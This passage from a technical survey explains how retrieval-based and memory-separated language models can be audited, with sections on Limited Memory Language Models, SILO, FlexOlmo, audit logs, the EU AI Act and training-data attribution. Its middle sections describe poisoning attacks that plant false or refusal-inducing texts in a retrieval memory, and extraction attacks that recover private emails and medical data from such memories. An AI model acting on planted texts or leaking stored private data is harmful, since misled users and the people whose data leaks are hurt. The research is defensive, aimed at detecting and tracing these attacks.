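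Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, using their test as a penalty during training. The software would plant part of an answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and lower its reward if the citation moved. This would discourage citations based on matching words without needing a second model as a judge. However, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of passages, while still recalling answers from training and citing whichever page agrees.

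## Models trained to keep facts outside their weights

A model trained to follow or cite retrieved passages still has knowledge stored in its weights, so a reader can rarely rule out that a fact came from them. A more radical approach is to stop the model from learning the facts at all. If the weights don't contain Napoleon's birthday, a model that states it correctly must have looked it up, and the retrieval record shows where the date came from.

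### Marking facts and masking them

In 2025, researchers at Cornell University introduced a kind of model trained to keep facts outside its weights, now called a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM). Their first paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), uses a sentence about Napoleon's birth to explain which knowledge they wanted to move out of the weights. Everyone has a mother who gave birth to them at some place and time, so this common knowledge can stay in the weights. The date, the town and his mother's name are specific to Napoleon and belong in a database.

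The published version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), represents each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of passages. The researchers used these to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which then marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and inserted a database call before each value. In simplified form, a marked sentence looks like this:

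Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The marked facts also filled the database, which has 54.6 million records about 9.5 million entities.

Training then proceeds as usual, with one change to the loss:

loss = − Σ mₜ · log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

The number mₜ is 0 for the looked-up value inside the braces and for the marker that closes the call, and 1 for every other token. Training therefore never adjusts the weights to make the date more likely inside the call, so the model isn't trained to recall it. The date after the braces counts towards the loss, but the model only has to copy it from the call. "Napoleon, Birth Date" also counts, so the model learns when to make a call and what to look up.

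When the trained model writes a call, the software turns the entity and relation into an embedding, finds the record with the most similar embedding and inserts its value. If no record is similar enough, it inserts "unknown". The model then continues writing. Each call leaves a human-readable log of the model's query and the returned value.

### With the database switched off

Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and a matching ordinary model for each. The table shows the results for the largest. The biography score is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports. In the completion test, the model must supply the missing fact at the end of a sentence.

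| Model | Biographies | Completing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM with its database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 |

With its database, the LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger and scored 34.0 and 60.5. The LMLM correctly answered 50.8 per cent of questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, compared with 29.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

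Zhao and colleagues take the drop in performance without the database as evidence that LMLMs retrieve facts instead of memorising them. The completion scores only partly support this, because the LMLM still reached about three quarters of the ordinary model's score without its database, and the other three models kept 75 to 81 per cent.

Some of these answers may be guesses. One test sentence begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model could guess the expected answer, "actor", without storing any facts about him in its weights. But the models had learned to rely on lookups, so a test without lookups may understate what their weights contain.

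In another, more direct test of the masking, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well the models predicted the looked-up values. The loss on those values fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high with masking. Masking therefore seems to work on the tokens it covers, and the remaining knowledge probably comes from tokens it doesn't cover.

The trained model still learns some facts because the annotating model misses them, and it can infer others from the rest of the text. For instance, it can infer from the name that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture. Zhao and colleagues concede that some knowledge remains in the weights and that researchers lack good tests for measuring it.

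### Between the lookups

A sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura shows that an LMLM can write details its records don't support. The largest model looked up his birth date, received January 27, 1997, and wrote it correctly. It then looked up the year he had joined a club. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", probably because the closest record named the club he joined, and the model wrote that he had joined Kawasaki Frontale in 2013. A smaller LMLM received the same value and gave the date as July 30, 2015. The returned value contained neither date, so the models must have supplied them.

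The larger model also looked up the manager under whom Itakura had become a regular player. The lookup returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". It then added, without a lookup, that he had played baseball as a boy.

An auditor can find the wrong manager by comparing the value in the log with the words that follow it. The auditor can't do this for the baseball story, because the model made no call. Completeness is therefore clear for some of an LMLM's words, but auditing the rest is much like auditing the output of any other model.

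The quality of the records also matters, because a model built the database from text. *KARLA* (2026) describes a method for organisations that already maintain a database and want a model to answer from it.

### Deleting a record

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The model had to forget 5 per cent of this material. A statistical test then compares it with a model that never learned the deleted facts. The model passes if the p-value is above 0.05, which means the test found no clear difference between the two.

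For the LMLM, the researchers deleted the relevant records without changing the weights. The model passed with a p-value of 0.31, and its general performance did not decline. A leading method that retrains the weights to suppress the unwanted answers also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but it lowered the model's general usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45.

Facts about real people are harder to delete. The invented authors appear nowhere else, and the researchers assumed the database covered everything about them. A real person's date of birth might be in several records, under "Birth Date" and "Born" or under two spellings of the name, and an editor would have to find them all. Even then, if the editor deleted Napoleon's birthday, the retriever might return Napoleon III's instead of "unknown".

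### Queries that nobody can read

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state at the point where it looks up a fact. The records are still short pieces of text, each linked to its source document, but they no longer have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. A memory built from Wikipedia held about 240 million records.

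On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a version of Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters answered 21.7 per cent correctly, compared with 1.3 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 0.5 per cent for Co-LMLM without its memory. On questions about rare subjects, the figures were 50.6, 18.9 and 17.3 per cent respectively. Co-LMLM clearly depends on its memory for these questions, but its low score without it doesn't prove that masking kept many facts out of its weights, because a small ordinary model stores few facts about such subjects anyway.

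The change improves accuracy but makes it harder to explain why the model retrieves a particular fact. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura, and gave it as the answer. Feldman and colleagues think the word "Photo" led the retriever to his name, but they can't check this by reading the query, as an auditor could with the earlier LMLM. They also trained a version that writes its queries as ordinary questions, but it was much less accurate, answering only 7.5 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly. With RETRO, by contrast, the retriever that was easier to explain also worked better.

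Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers about rare subjects, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of those cases the retrieved records didn't contain the answer, and in 12 the model didn't query for it. In only one case did the model have the right fact but not use it. For questions that need a single fact, the retrieved record therefore largely explains the answer.

They also tested their software for marking facts in the training text. In extracts from 25 Wikipedia articles, it missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 per cent. At that rate, it would leave millions of facts unmasked in a collection with hundreds of millions.

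### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) had earlier separated weights from memory because training on copyrighted books or private records carries legal risk, and removing their influence from the weights afterwards is barely feasible. They sorted text by its licence rather than by whether it stated facts. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and on permissively licensed software and other material. They put riskier text, such as news, recent books, emails and clinical notes, only in an external memory.

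The table compares SILO's perplexity on eight kinds of text with that of Pythia, a model of similar size that other researchers had trained mostly on the riskier kind of text. It also shows how much of SILO's disadvantage the memory removed. This memory worked like kNN-LM's, so stored next words contributed directly to each prediction.

| Text | SILO without memory | SILO with memory | Pythia | Share of gap closed |
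|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

The average of 91 per cent overstates SILO's overall performance, because its large lead on news and clinical notes offsets its deficits elsewhere. Capping each of the eight shares at 100 per cent would lower the average to 76 per cent. SILO also had an advantage in the test because it had a separate memory for each kind of text, filled with more text of that kind, while Pythia had no memory. When Min and colleagues put retrieved text into SILO's input instead, SILO closed only 27 per cent of the gap.

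The memory allows a prediction to be attributed to someone's text. In one example, a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel breaks off just before the name of the wizards' prison, Azkaban. The closest record comes from the fourth novel, where a character describes being sent to Azkaban without a trial. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could receive credit or payment whenever their text contributes. Anyone running such a scheme would have to choose how to measure contribution, since a record's contribution in kNN-LM can differ a good deal from how much the prediction would lose if the record were removed.

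Owners can also withdraw their text from the memory. Min and colleagues measured SILO's perplexity on each Harry Potter novel with the other six in its memory, and again with none of them. The average was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no memory at all. Removing the novels took away most of the memory's benefit, and the rest came from other books.

Min and colleagues guarantee that deleted text no longer contributes to any prediction. The guarantee covers the copy in the memory, but the same words may also appear in the training text. SILO's weights were trained on Hacker News discussions, for instance, where people could have quoted the novels. The model may also copy from the memory word for word, and developers may still need permission to store a copyrighted work there.

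If the sorting by licence was thorough, restricted text can affect SILO's predictions only through the memory, and the retrieved records show how. This guarantee is useful but partial, because the model's general command of language comes from the permissive text, whose influence nobody can trace in this way. The model trained on that text also limits accuracy. When Min and colleagues replaced SILO's own predictions with Pythia's, most of the remaining gap disappeared. Using Pythia's embeddings to search the memory helped much less.

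### Withdrawing a whole dataset

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) still lets data owners withdraw their data, but no longer keeps that data as readable records. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token. Each data owner trains one expert on their own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model, without having to share the data. Developers then combine the experts into one model with up to 37 billion parameters.

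In the test, seven datasets, including news, creative writing and Reddit posts, stood in for private collections. The combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41 per cent across 31 tasks. If an owner withdraws, the developers remove that owner's expert. The owner's data has no effect on the rest of the model, because the owner changed only the expert and its entry in the router.

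This guarantee holds only if the shared parts are frozen. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes another way to combine experts, which averages some of their parameters. Keeping the full average after removing an expert retains some of that expert's influence, so the paper recommends this only where perfect unlearning isn't necessary.

A log of FlexOlmo's router would show which experts processed each word and how much weight each received. An auditor could learn that the news expert contributed to a sentence, but not which of the articles it was trained on mattered. Removing an expert withdraws its whole dataset, so a novelist whose book is in the creative-writing dataset can't withdraw that book alone unless the owner retrains the expert.

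### External memories without readable text

Other designs also store knowledge apart from the main network, but as numbers. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) defines explicit memory as stored information that exists independently of the current calculation and a system can access or update separately. This definition includes blocks of parameters, so a memory can be explicit even if people can't read it.

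*Memory³* (2024) describes a model that converts texts into the kind of numbers its attention calculation uses, stores a small selection of them, and loads them when they are relevant. The paper compares these memories to "retrievable model parameters". A log can list which memories the model loaded. If the developers kept the link to the original text, an auditor can read that text, but the model received only the selected numbers, which may be missing a fact that the text contains.

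*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from researchers at Apple, adds a large bank of parameter blocks to a small model. The bank has four levels. The first has 16 blocks, and each later level has 16 times as many as the one before, so the fourth has 65,536. For each input, the system fetches a suitable block from every level. Blocks at the first level learn the most common knowledge, and those at the fourth learn the most specific.

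Suppose the traveller asks about Scottish money and the log shows that the system fetched block 31,207 from the fourth level. The log provides some provenance, because the developers could look up which documents had trained that block. But on average those documents would make up 1/65,536 of the training text, or about 15 million tokens in a collection of a trillion. The log wouldn't show which sentence had supplied the answer, and an editor who deleted the block would also remove everything else stored in it.

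DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses short sequences of tokens to look up learned lists of numbers. Its largest version keeps 18.5 billion of its 39.5 billion parameters in this memory. An auditor can read the lookup key but not the stored content, the reverse of Co-LMLM. For example, an auditor could see that the words "Bank of England" had triggered a lookup, but the lookup would return a list of numbers that training had adjusted over many different passages, with no statement about the bank to check or correct.

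All three systems provide provenance in a technical sense, because they can identify the item they retrieved. Auditors could remove an item and see whether the answer changes. But they couldn't tell from the item whether it was true, outdated or relevant, and the original argument for retrieval was that it would make these judgements possible. Feldman and colleagues similarly criticise this family of memories as "not directly inspectable or editable".

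*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines the two approaches, using both learned memories and a store of explicit facts that developers can update. In its tests on factual questions, the explicit store held question-answer pairs. People could read and correct these pairs, but not the learned memories.

### Facts and the skills that combine them

Suppose a traveller asks whether round pound coins left over from a trip in 2015 are still legal tender. An LMLM might look up when the round pound ceased to be legal tender, receive 15 October 2017 and answer no. The record shows where the date came from, but not how the model used its weights to select that lookup and to work out that a coin from 2015 might no longer be valid.

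Zhao and colleagues tested whether an LMLM can combine facts that an editor has changed. They fine-tuned their largest model on 5,334 questions that each required a chain of lookups, then gave it a database with altered facts and asked it 1,000 new questions. The model gave the answer that followed from the altered facts 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for the best earlier method. The benchmark supplied a complete and correct set of records, so missing facts can't explain the model's errors on the other 30 per cent.

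In a much smaller test from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model answered 19 questions about drugs that each required two facts. It got none right without the facts and 15 right when a retriever supplied them. It got only 6 right when it received all 500 facts in the collection at once, even though these included the necessary ones.

A chain of lookups reveals more about a model's reasoning than a list of five retrieved passages would. If an LMLM looks up a book's author and then that author's birthplace, an auditor can see which facts it was connecting and often where the chain went wrong. But the log records only the steps that involved a lookup, and the reason for each step remains in the weights.

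Moving facts out of the weights doesn't seem to damage a model's command of language. On five language-understanding tests, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8 per cent and its ordinary counterpart 37.7. However, guessing would score 30.7, so results from models this small can't show whether advanced reasoning would also remain intact. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) points to evidence that facts and general reasoning skills overlap in the same weights, which would make them hard to separate cleanly.

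*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems for building the store of facts separately from the reasoning that uses it, because failures in reasoning then can't be used to improve the records. Its method learns what to store and how to reason with it at the same time, and people can still edit the facts without retraining the model.

*HRM-Text* (2026) proposes a sharper division between a compact model for reasoning and a separate supply of facts. Its model did well on mathematics after training on only 40 billion unique tokens, but it doesn't yet have an external memory. If such a system succeeds, its records could account for most of the facts in an answer, but researchers would still have to study the compact model's weights to explain the reasoning.

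## Tracing a wrong answer to a faulty document

An editor who can delete any record from an external memory still has to know which one to delete. Suppose the travel company's assistant tells a traveller to bring euros to Scotland. The memory may contain a page that is false, outdated or planted to mislead the assistant. An auditor has to find that page, remove it and confirm that the answer changes. This is easier than explaining the whole prediction, because the auditor only needs to find which records must change for the answer to change.

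### An audit step by step

The audit begins with what the system stored when it answered. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a log that holds the question, the ranked list of retrieved records, the exact text the model received and the answer. It also marks where each record begins and ends in that text, so that an auditor can blank out one record and leave the others as they were. With this log and a copy of the memory as it stood at the time, the auditor can proceed as follows:

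1. Give the stored text to the same version of the model and check that it still answers "euros".
2. Ask the question without any records, to see whether the model makes the same mistake from its weights.
3. Blank out the suspect records in the stored text and run the model again.
4. Search the old copy of the memory for the same error in records that ranked too low for the retriever to return.
5. Correct or delete the faulty records in the live memory.
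6. Ask the live system the original question again, along with a few rewordings of it.

The third and sixth steps test different things. Blanking out a record keeps the rest of the input fixed, but deleting it from the memory lets the retriever fetch a replacement, which may also affect the answer.

Cui and Liu illustrate the third step with a system that gives Australia's capital as Sydney. Of the three passages it retrieved, one correctly names Canberra, one describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and one falsely names Sydney as the capital. A search for the word "Sydney" would flag the last two, but blanking out each passage in turn identifies the false one, because the error weakens most when that passage is removed. Their software then blanks out single sentences and phrases within that passage to find a short stretch of text whose removal stops the error.

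### Two copies of the same error

This procedure can fail if two passages contain the same mistake. Suppose the assistant retrieved five passages for the question about Scottish money, and two of them, from an old visitor guide and a blog post, give the euro as the currency. The table shows the probability of "euros" after the auditor removes different passages.

| Passages removed | Probability of "euros" |
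|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Old visitor guide (Scotland uses the euro) | 0.80 |
| Blog post (take euros to Scotland) | 0.80 |
| Banknote page (Scottish banks issue pound notes) | 0.95 |
| Castle opening hours | 0.80 |
| Ferry timetable | 0.80 |
| Visitor guide and blog post | 0.02 |

When the five passages are removed one at a time, only removing the correct page makes a difference, and it makes the error more likely. An auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither faulty passage contributed to the error.

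The auditor could then remove passages in pairs. This would take 10 runs for five passages and 190 for 20, but testing every combination of 20 passages would take more than a million. Randl and colleagues note that Shapley values, which average over such combinations, are feasible only for small numbers of documents.

A test that needs fewer runs gives the model one passage at a time. Five runs are enough to find both the guide and the blog post if the model answers "euros" with each of them alone but not with any of the others. This test misses errors that arise only from two passages together. Suppose one page wrongly states that the Skye tour costs the same as the Dublin tour, and another correctly gives the Dublin price as 80 euros. The assistant may quote 80 euros for Skye, although neither page alone leads to that answer.

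Repeated facts are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one collection, 19.5 per cent of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. In a larger sample from the same collection, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements.

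Yuan and colleagues then covered up facts in the documents and asked four models again. Each model got 25 to 32 questions that it had answered correctly when its input contained at least one extra copy of the fact. When only the marked source was covered, 76 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 per cent when every copy they had found was covered. Removing only the marked source would therefore have wrongly suggested that roughly half of these answers didn't depend on the fact.

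Covering every copy still doesn't show which one the model used. An editor who only wants to repair the assistant can delete both the guide and the blog post. But someone who wants to know whether the guide's writer or the blogger caused the traveller's problem can't find out this way.

The auditor also has to find the copies. In the same study, a search for key words and numbers found 88 per cent of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it returned contained one, because a figure such as "41%" appears on many unrelated pages. When a model checked each candidate, about two thirds of the pages it accepted contained a copy, but it found only 55 per cent of the pages with copies.

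Repetition may also make an error more persuasive. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeating a claim in different words changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents did. In another experiment it cites, duplicating a record word for word left accuracy unchanged.

### How well automatic tracing works

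Researchers have automated parts of this audit, mainly to find planted documents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It fetches the five closest records, and a language model judges whether each one steers the reader towards that answer. The software removes the flagged records, fetches the next closest and repeats the process until it has five that the model has judged harmless. If copies of a planted document move up the ranking as others are removed, the model judges them too.

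The researchers planted five false texts for each question in three large collections. For each collection, they gathered 50 wrong answers caused by each of three kinds of planted text. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

They also asked the answering model which records it had used. For two of the three kinds of planted text, its reports left out 17 to 33 per cent of the planted records. The reports could still have been accurate, since a model given five copies of a claim may use only one. But an editor who relied on them would leave the other copies in the memory.

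*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a second, later system built by most of the same researchers. RAGOrigin scores each record on three measures: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well a small language model can predict the question from the record, and how probable the record makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the records into a suspicious group and a harmless one.

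To decide how far down the ranking to look, RAGOrigin gives the model the records in batches of five and stops once half of the batches tested have not produced the wrong answer. If the first two batches produce "euros" and the next two don't, it examines 20 records. When the researchers limited it to the five records the assistant had retrieved, it missed up to 80 per cent of the planted texts. This is probably partly because it always divides the records into two groups, so if all five are false, it has to label some of them harmless.

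The main tests used five question collections and nine kinds of planted text, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the harmless records and missed less than 1 per cent of the planted ones. RAGForensics did nearly as well on five kinds. The other four kinds make an assistant refuse to answer, and RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 per cent of these texts on two of the collections. Zhang and colleagues think that instructions in these texts also misled the model judging them.

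ContextCite, which scores passages by deleting text at random, did much worse than RAGOrigin. It missed 24 to 36 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged a similar share of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a single measure, but duplication may also have contributed, since they planted five texts for each question. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite divides the credit for a fact among its copies, so each copy looks less important.

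With eight graphics processors, RAGOrigin took only about two seconds to trace each wrong answer, compared with 1.3 seconds for the assistant to answer a question.

Most of the text in a faulty document may be harmless, so Cui and Liu measured how precisely such tools locate the false part. On Natural Questions, 92 to 98 per cent of the text flagged by tools that work on whole passages was harmless, compared with 0.3 to 13 per cent for their own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other tools were not designed to pick out parts of a passage. But when Cui and Liu adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to flag parts of passages, 18 to 71 per cent of the flagged text was still harmless. On a noisier collection of web pages, the figure for their own method rose to as much as 23 per cent.

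Their method can trace an answer only if it matches a false statement in the retrieved text. GPT-5 mini, one of the six models they tested, seldom gave such an answer and declined to answer in 88 to 97 per cent of cases. Planted text may still have made the assistant useless in those cases, but the auditor has no false statement to search for in the retrieved text.

### Errors that nobody planted

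All these error rates were measured on planted texts, and ordinary mistakes may be harder to trace. A planted text has no effect unless it ranks highly for a particular question, and RAGOrigin relies on this. An outdated guide that mentions the euro in passing may not stand out from the harmless pages around it.

Tracing also doesn't establish that a document is false. When kNN-LM wrongly named Asda as the UK's largest supermarket chain, the error traced back to an accurate news report. RAGForensics prompts its judging model to ignore whether a text is true, so it might flag a report like this, and an editor who trusted the flag would delete a correct document. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could exploit such tools by reporting correct answers as wrong, and they recommend that a person check each case.

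Some errors come from the model's weights. To identify these, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the same question without any records and see whether it repeats the mistake. This test correctly identified 97 per cent of errors that had occurred without any planted text.

The test is less reliable when the weights and the memory contain the same mistake. An auditor would then attribute the wrong answer to the weights and leave the faulty record in the memory, although correcting that record might have fixed the answer.

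### The price in privacy

A memory that auditors can read may also leak private information to people who have no right to see it. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* that kNN-LMs were more likely to leak private information from their memory than ordinary models were from their weights. Removing private details from the text eliminated the risk when those details were easy to detect.

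Later systems that put retrieved text into a chatbot's input had the same weakness. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover private emails and medical conversations from these systems' memories with only an ordinary user's access. They succeeded with all 16 systems they tested, and recovered 35 per cent of the data from one that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

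Retrieval can also reduce leaks of private data from a model's weights. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract real contact details from three older models trained on company emails. The external memory contained only Wikipedia text with none of these details. In ten-turn conversations, retrieval reduced leaks by 74 to 83 per cent if the system cleared the conversation after each turn, but by only 26 to 38 per cent if it kept the full history. Random passages gave most of the same protection when the system cleared the history, so relevance mattered less than having extra text in the input.

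The study also shows why an audit needs a record of the exact input. Of the contact details in the models' replies, 29 to 53 per cent were already in the text the models had received. Without a record of that text, an auditor could have mistaken these details for leaks from the weights.

An audit log that stores users' questions beside private passages creates a privacy risk. Old copies of the memory also keep records that people have since asked the company to delete. If the company erases those copies, auditors may be unable to reproduce the answers that relied on them.

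### What an outside auditor needs

A company can trace errors in its own assistant, but an outsider can do so only if the company shares the assistant's memory and logs, keeps old versions of the system, and allows re-runs.

Fixed versions matter because a newer model may answer correctly from the same text, which would hide the error. Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same input. GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong in this way on 3 per cent of Yuan and colleagues' control questions. An auditor should therefore repeat the original run several times before removing anything.

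The memory can also change after a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answers had occurred, and RAGOrigin still found nearly all the planted texts. But the planted texts were still in the memory. If an editor has already corrected the faulty guide, investigators need an old copy of the memory to show that the guide caused the traveller's answer.

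Some of the necessary logging is already available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes logs of the retrieved documents, the text passed to the model and the citations the model produced. It rates this logging as ready for use, with products from four vendors, but none of the four provides cryptographic evidence of where the documents in the memory came from.

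An outsider also needs to be sure that nobody has altered the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match.

A company that controls the whole log could still change an entry and recompute every later hash. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep, therefore doesn't count a chain as independently checkable if only the system has signed it. An outsider must be able to compare the chain with something the system did not write. For example, the company could send the latest hash to the auditor every night.

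Sometimes the audit trail has to start before retrieval. If the guide's prices came from a spreadsheet with a faulty formula, correcting the guide won't keep the mistake out of the next edition. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log that covers such data processing as well as the documents, retrievals and model outputs.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of this logging, but the duty does not yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. This was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built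 into regulated products. An ordinary travel assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires only records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the database the system searched. It does not explicitly require other systems to store retrieved passages or old versions of a memory. Regulators can request the logs, but the Act gives independent auditors no general right to see them or to rerun the system.

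Since 2 August 2025, a separate duty has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Companies whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the agreed amendment left the obligations for general-purpose models in place. The summary describes the main collections used in training. It doesn't cover documents that a travel company later adds to an external memory, so it wouldn't help an auditor find the faulty guide.

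## Tracing a model that retrieves nothing

An ordinary language model doesn't list sources for its answers, but researchers can look for them afterwards. The better they can do this, the less retrieval adds to transparency. They have two main methods. Text matching searches the training data for documents that share wording with the answer. Training data attribution estimates how the answer would differ if the model had been trained without a particular example.

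The methods suit different purposes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which traces how training data shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an output. This is the distinction between explaining an answer and checking it, applied to training data. For example, a price list that never mentions Scotland can help cause the answer "pound" by making the word more likely, without being evidence that the answer is correct.

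### Matching the wording

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so the tool can search everything a model trained on. For the largest model it supports, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run on past the end of a sentence.
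2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the word-matching method, using the question and answer together as the query.

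In the first step, the software uses an index because reading the whole collection would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the software looks up where the answer from that word onwards would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 real conversations.

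When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the model's training documents, and the user could follow a link to the original web page. In another case, the model correctly solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data.

Liu and colleagues rightly warn against interpreting the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the tool shows ten, and the model might have put the phrase together without any of them. The tool also matches words regardless of context, so a match for "Scotland uses the euro" could come from a list of common misconceptions.

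OLMoTrace can also miss a document that mattered, because the model may have learned a fact from a differently worded source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

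Finding an exact copy of a problem in the training data doesn't show that the model learned from it. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) added problems from a mathematics test to a small model's training data. A tool that compares embeddings found the copy for 89.8 per cent of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2 per cent of those it hadn't.

### Estimating the effect of an example

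The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to train the model again without it, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. This would take one training run per example. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

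L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L(example) gives how the loss on the training example would change with a tiny change in each weight, so it shows which way the example pushed the weights during training. ∇L(answer) is the corresponding gradient for the answer under investigation. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse turns the push into an estimate of where the weights would have settled without the example. A positive influence means the model would have assigned the answer a lower probability if it had trained without the example.

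Suppose a model has only two weights, and we ignore H. If the gradients are (2, 1) for a guidebook sentence and (3, −1) for the answer "pound", the sentence's influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so it made "pound" more likely. A recipe with gradients (−1, 2) has an influence of −5, so it made "pound" less likely.

For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method that uses H approximates it. TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves H out. It multiplies the two gradients at several points during training and adds up the results.

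The formula also rests on assumptions that do not hold for language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that it assumes a model has reached a true minimum of its training loss, whereas developers usually stop training earlier. Retraining involves chance, which can hide the effect of a single example. Leaving out one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If several training pages repeat a fact, removing one may change little because the others still supply it, and the same is true of retrieved passages.

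### Losing to a word search

*Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for tracing facts. It contains about 552,000 sentences from summaries of Wikipedia articles, each labelled with the facts it states, and 31,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. For each question, a method had to rank the sentences that state the fact higher than distractors, which included the 100 best results from BM25, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones.

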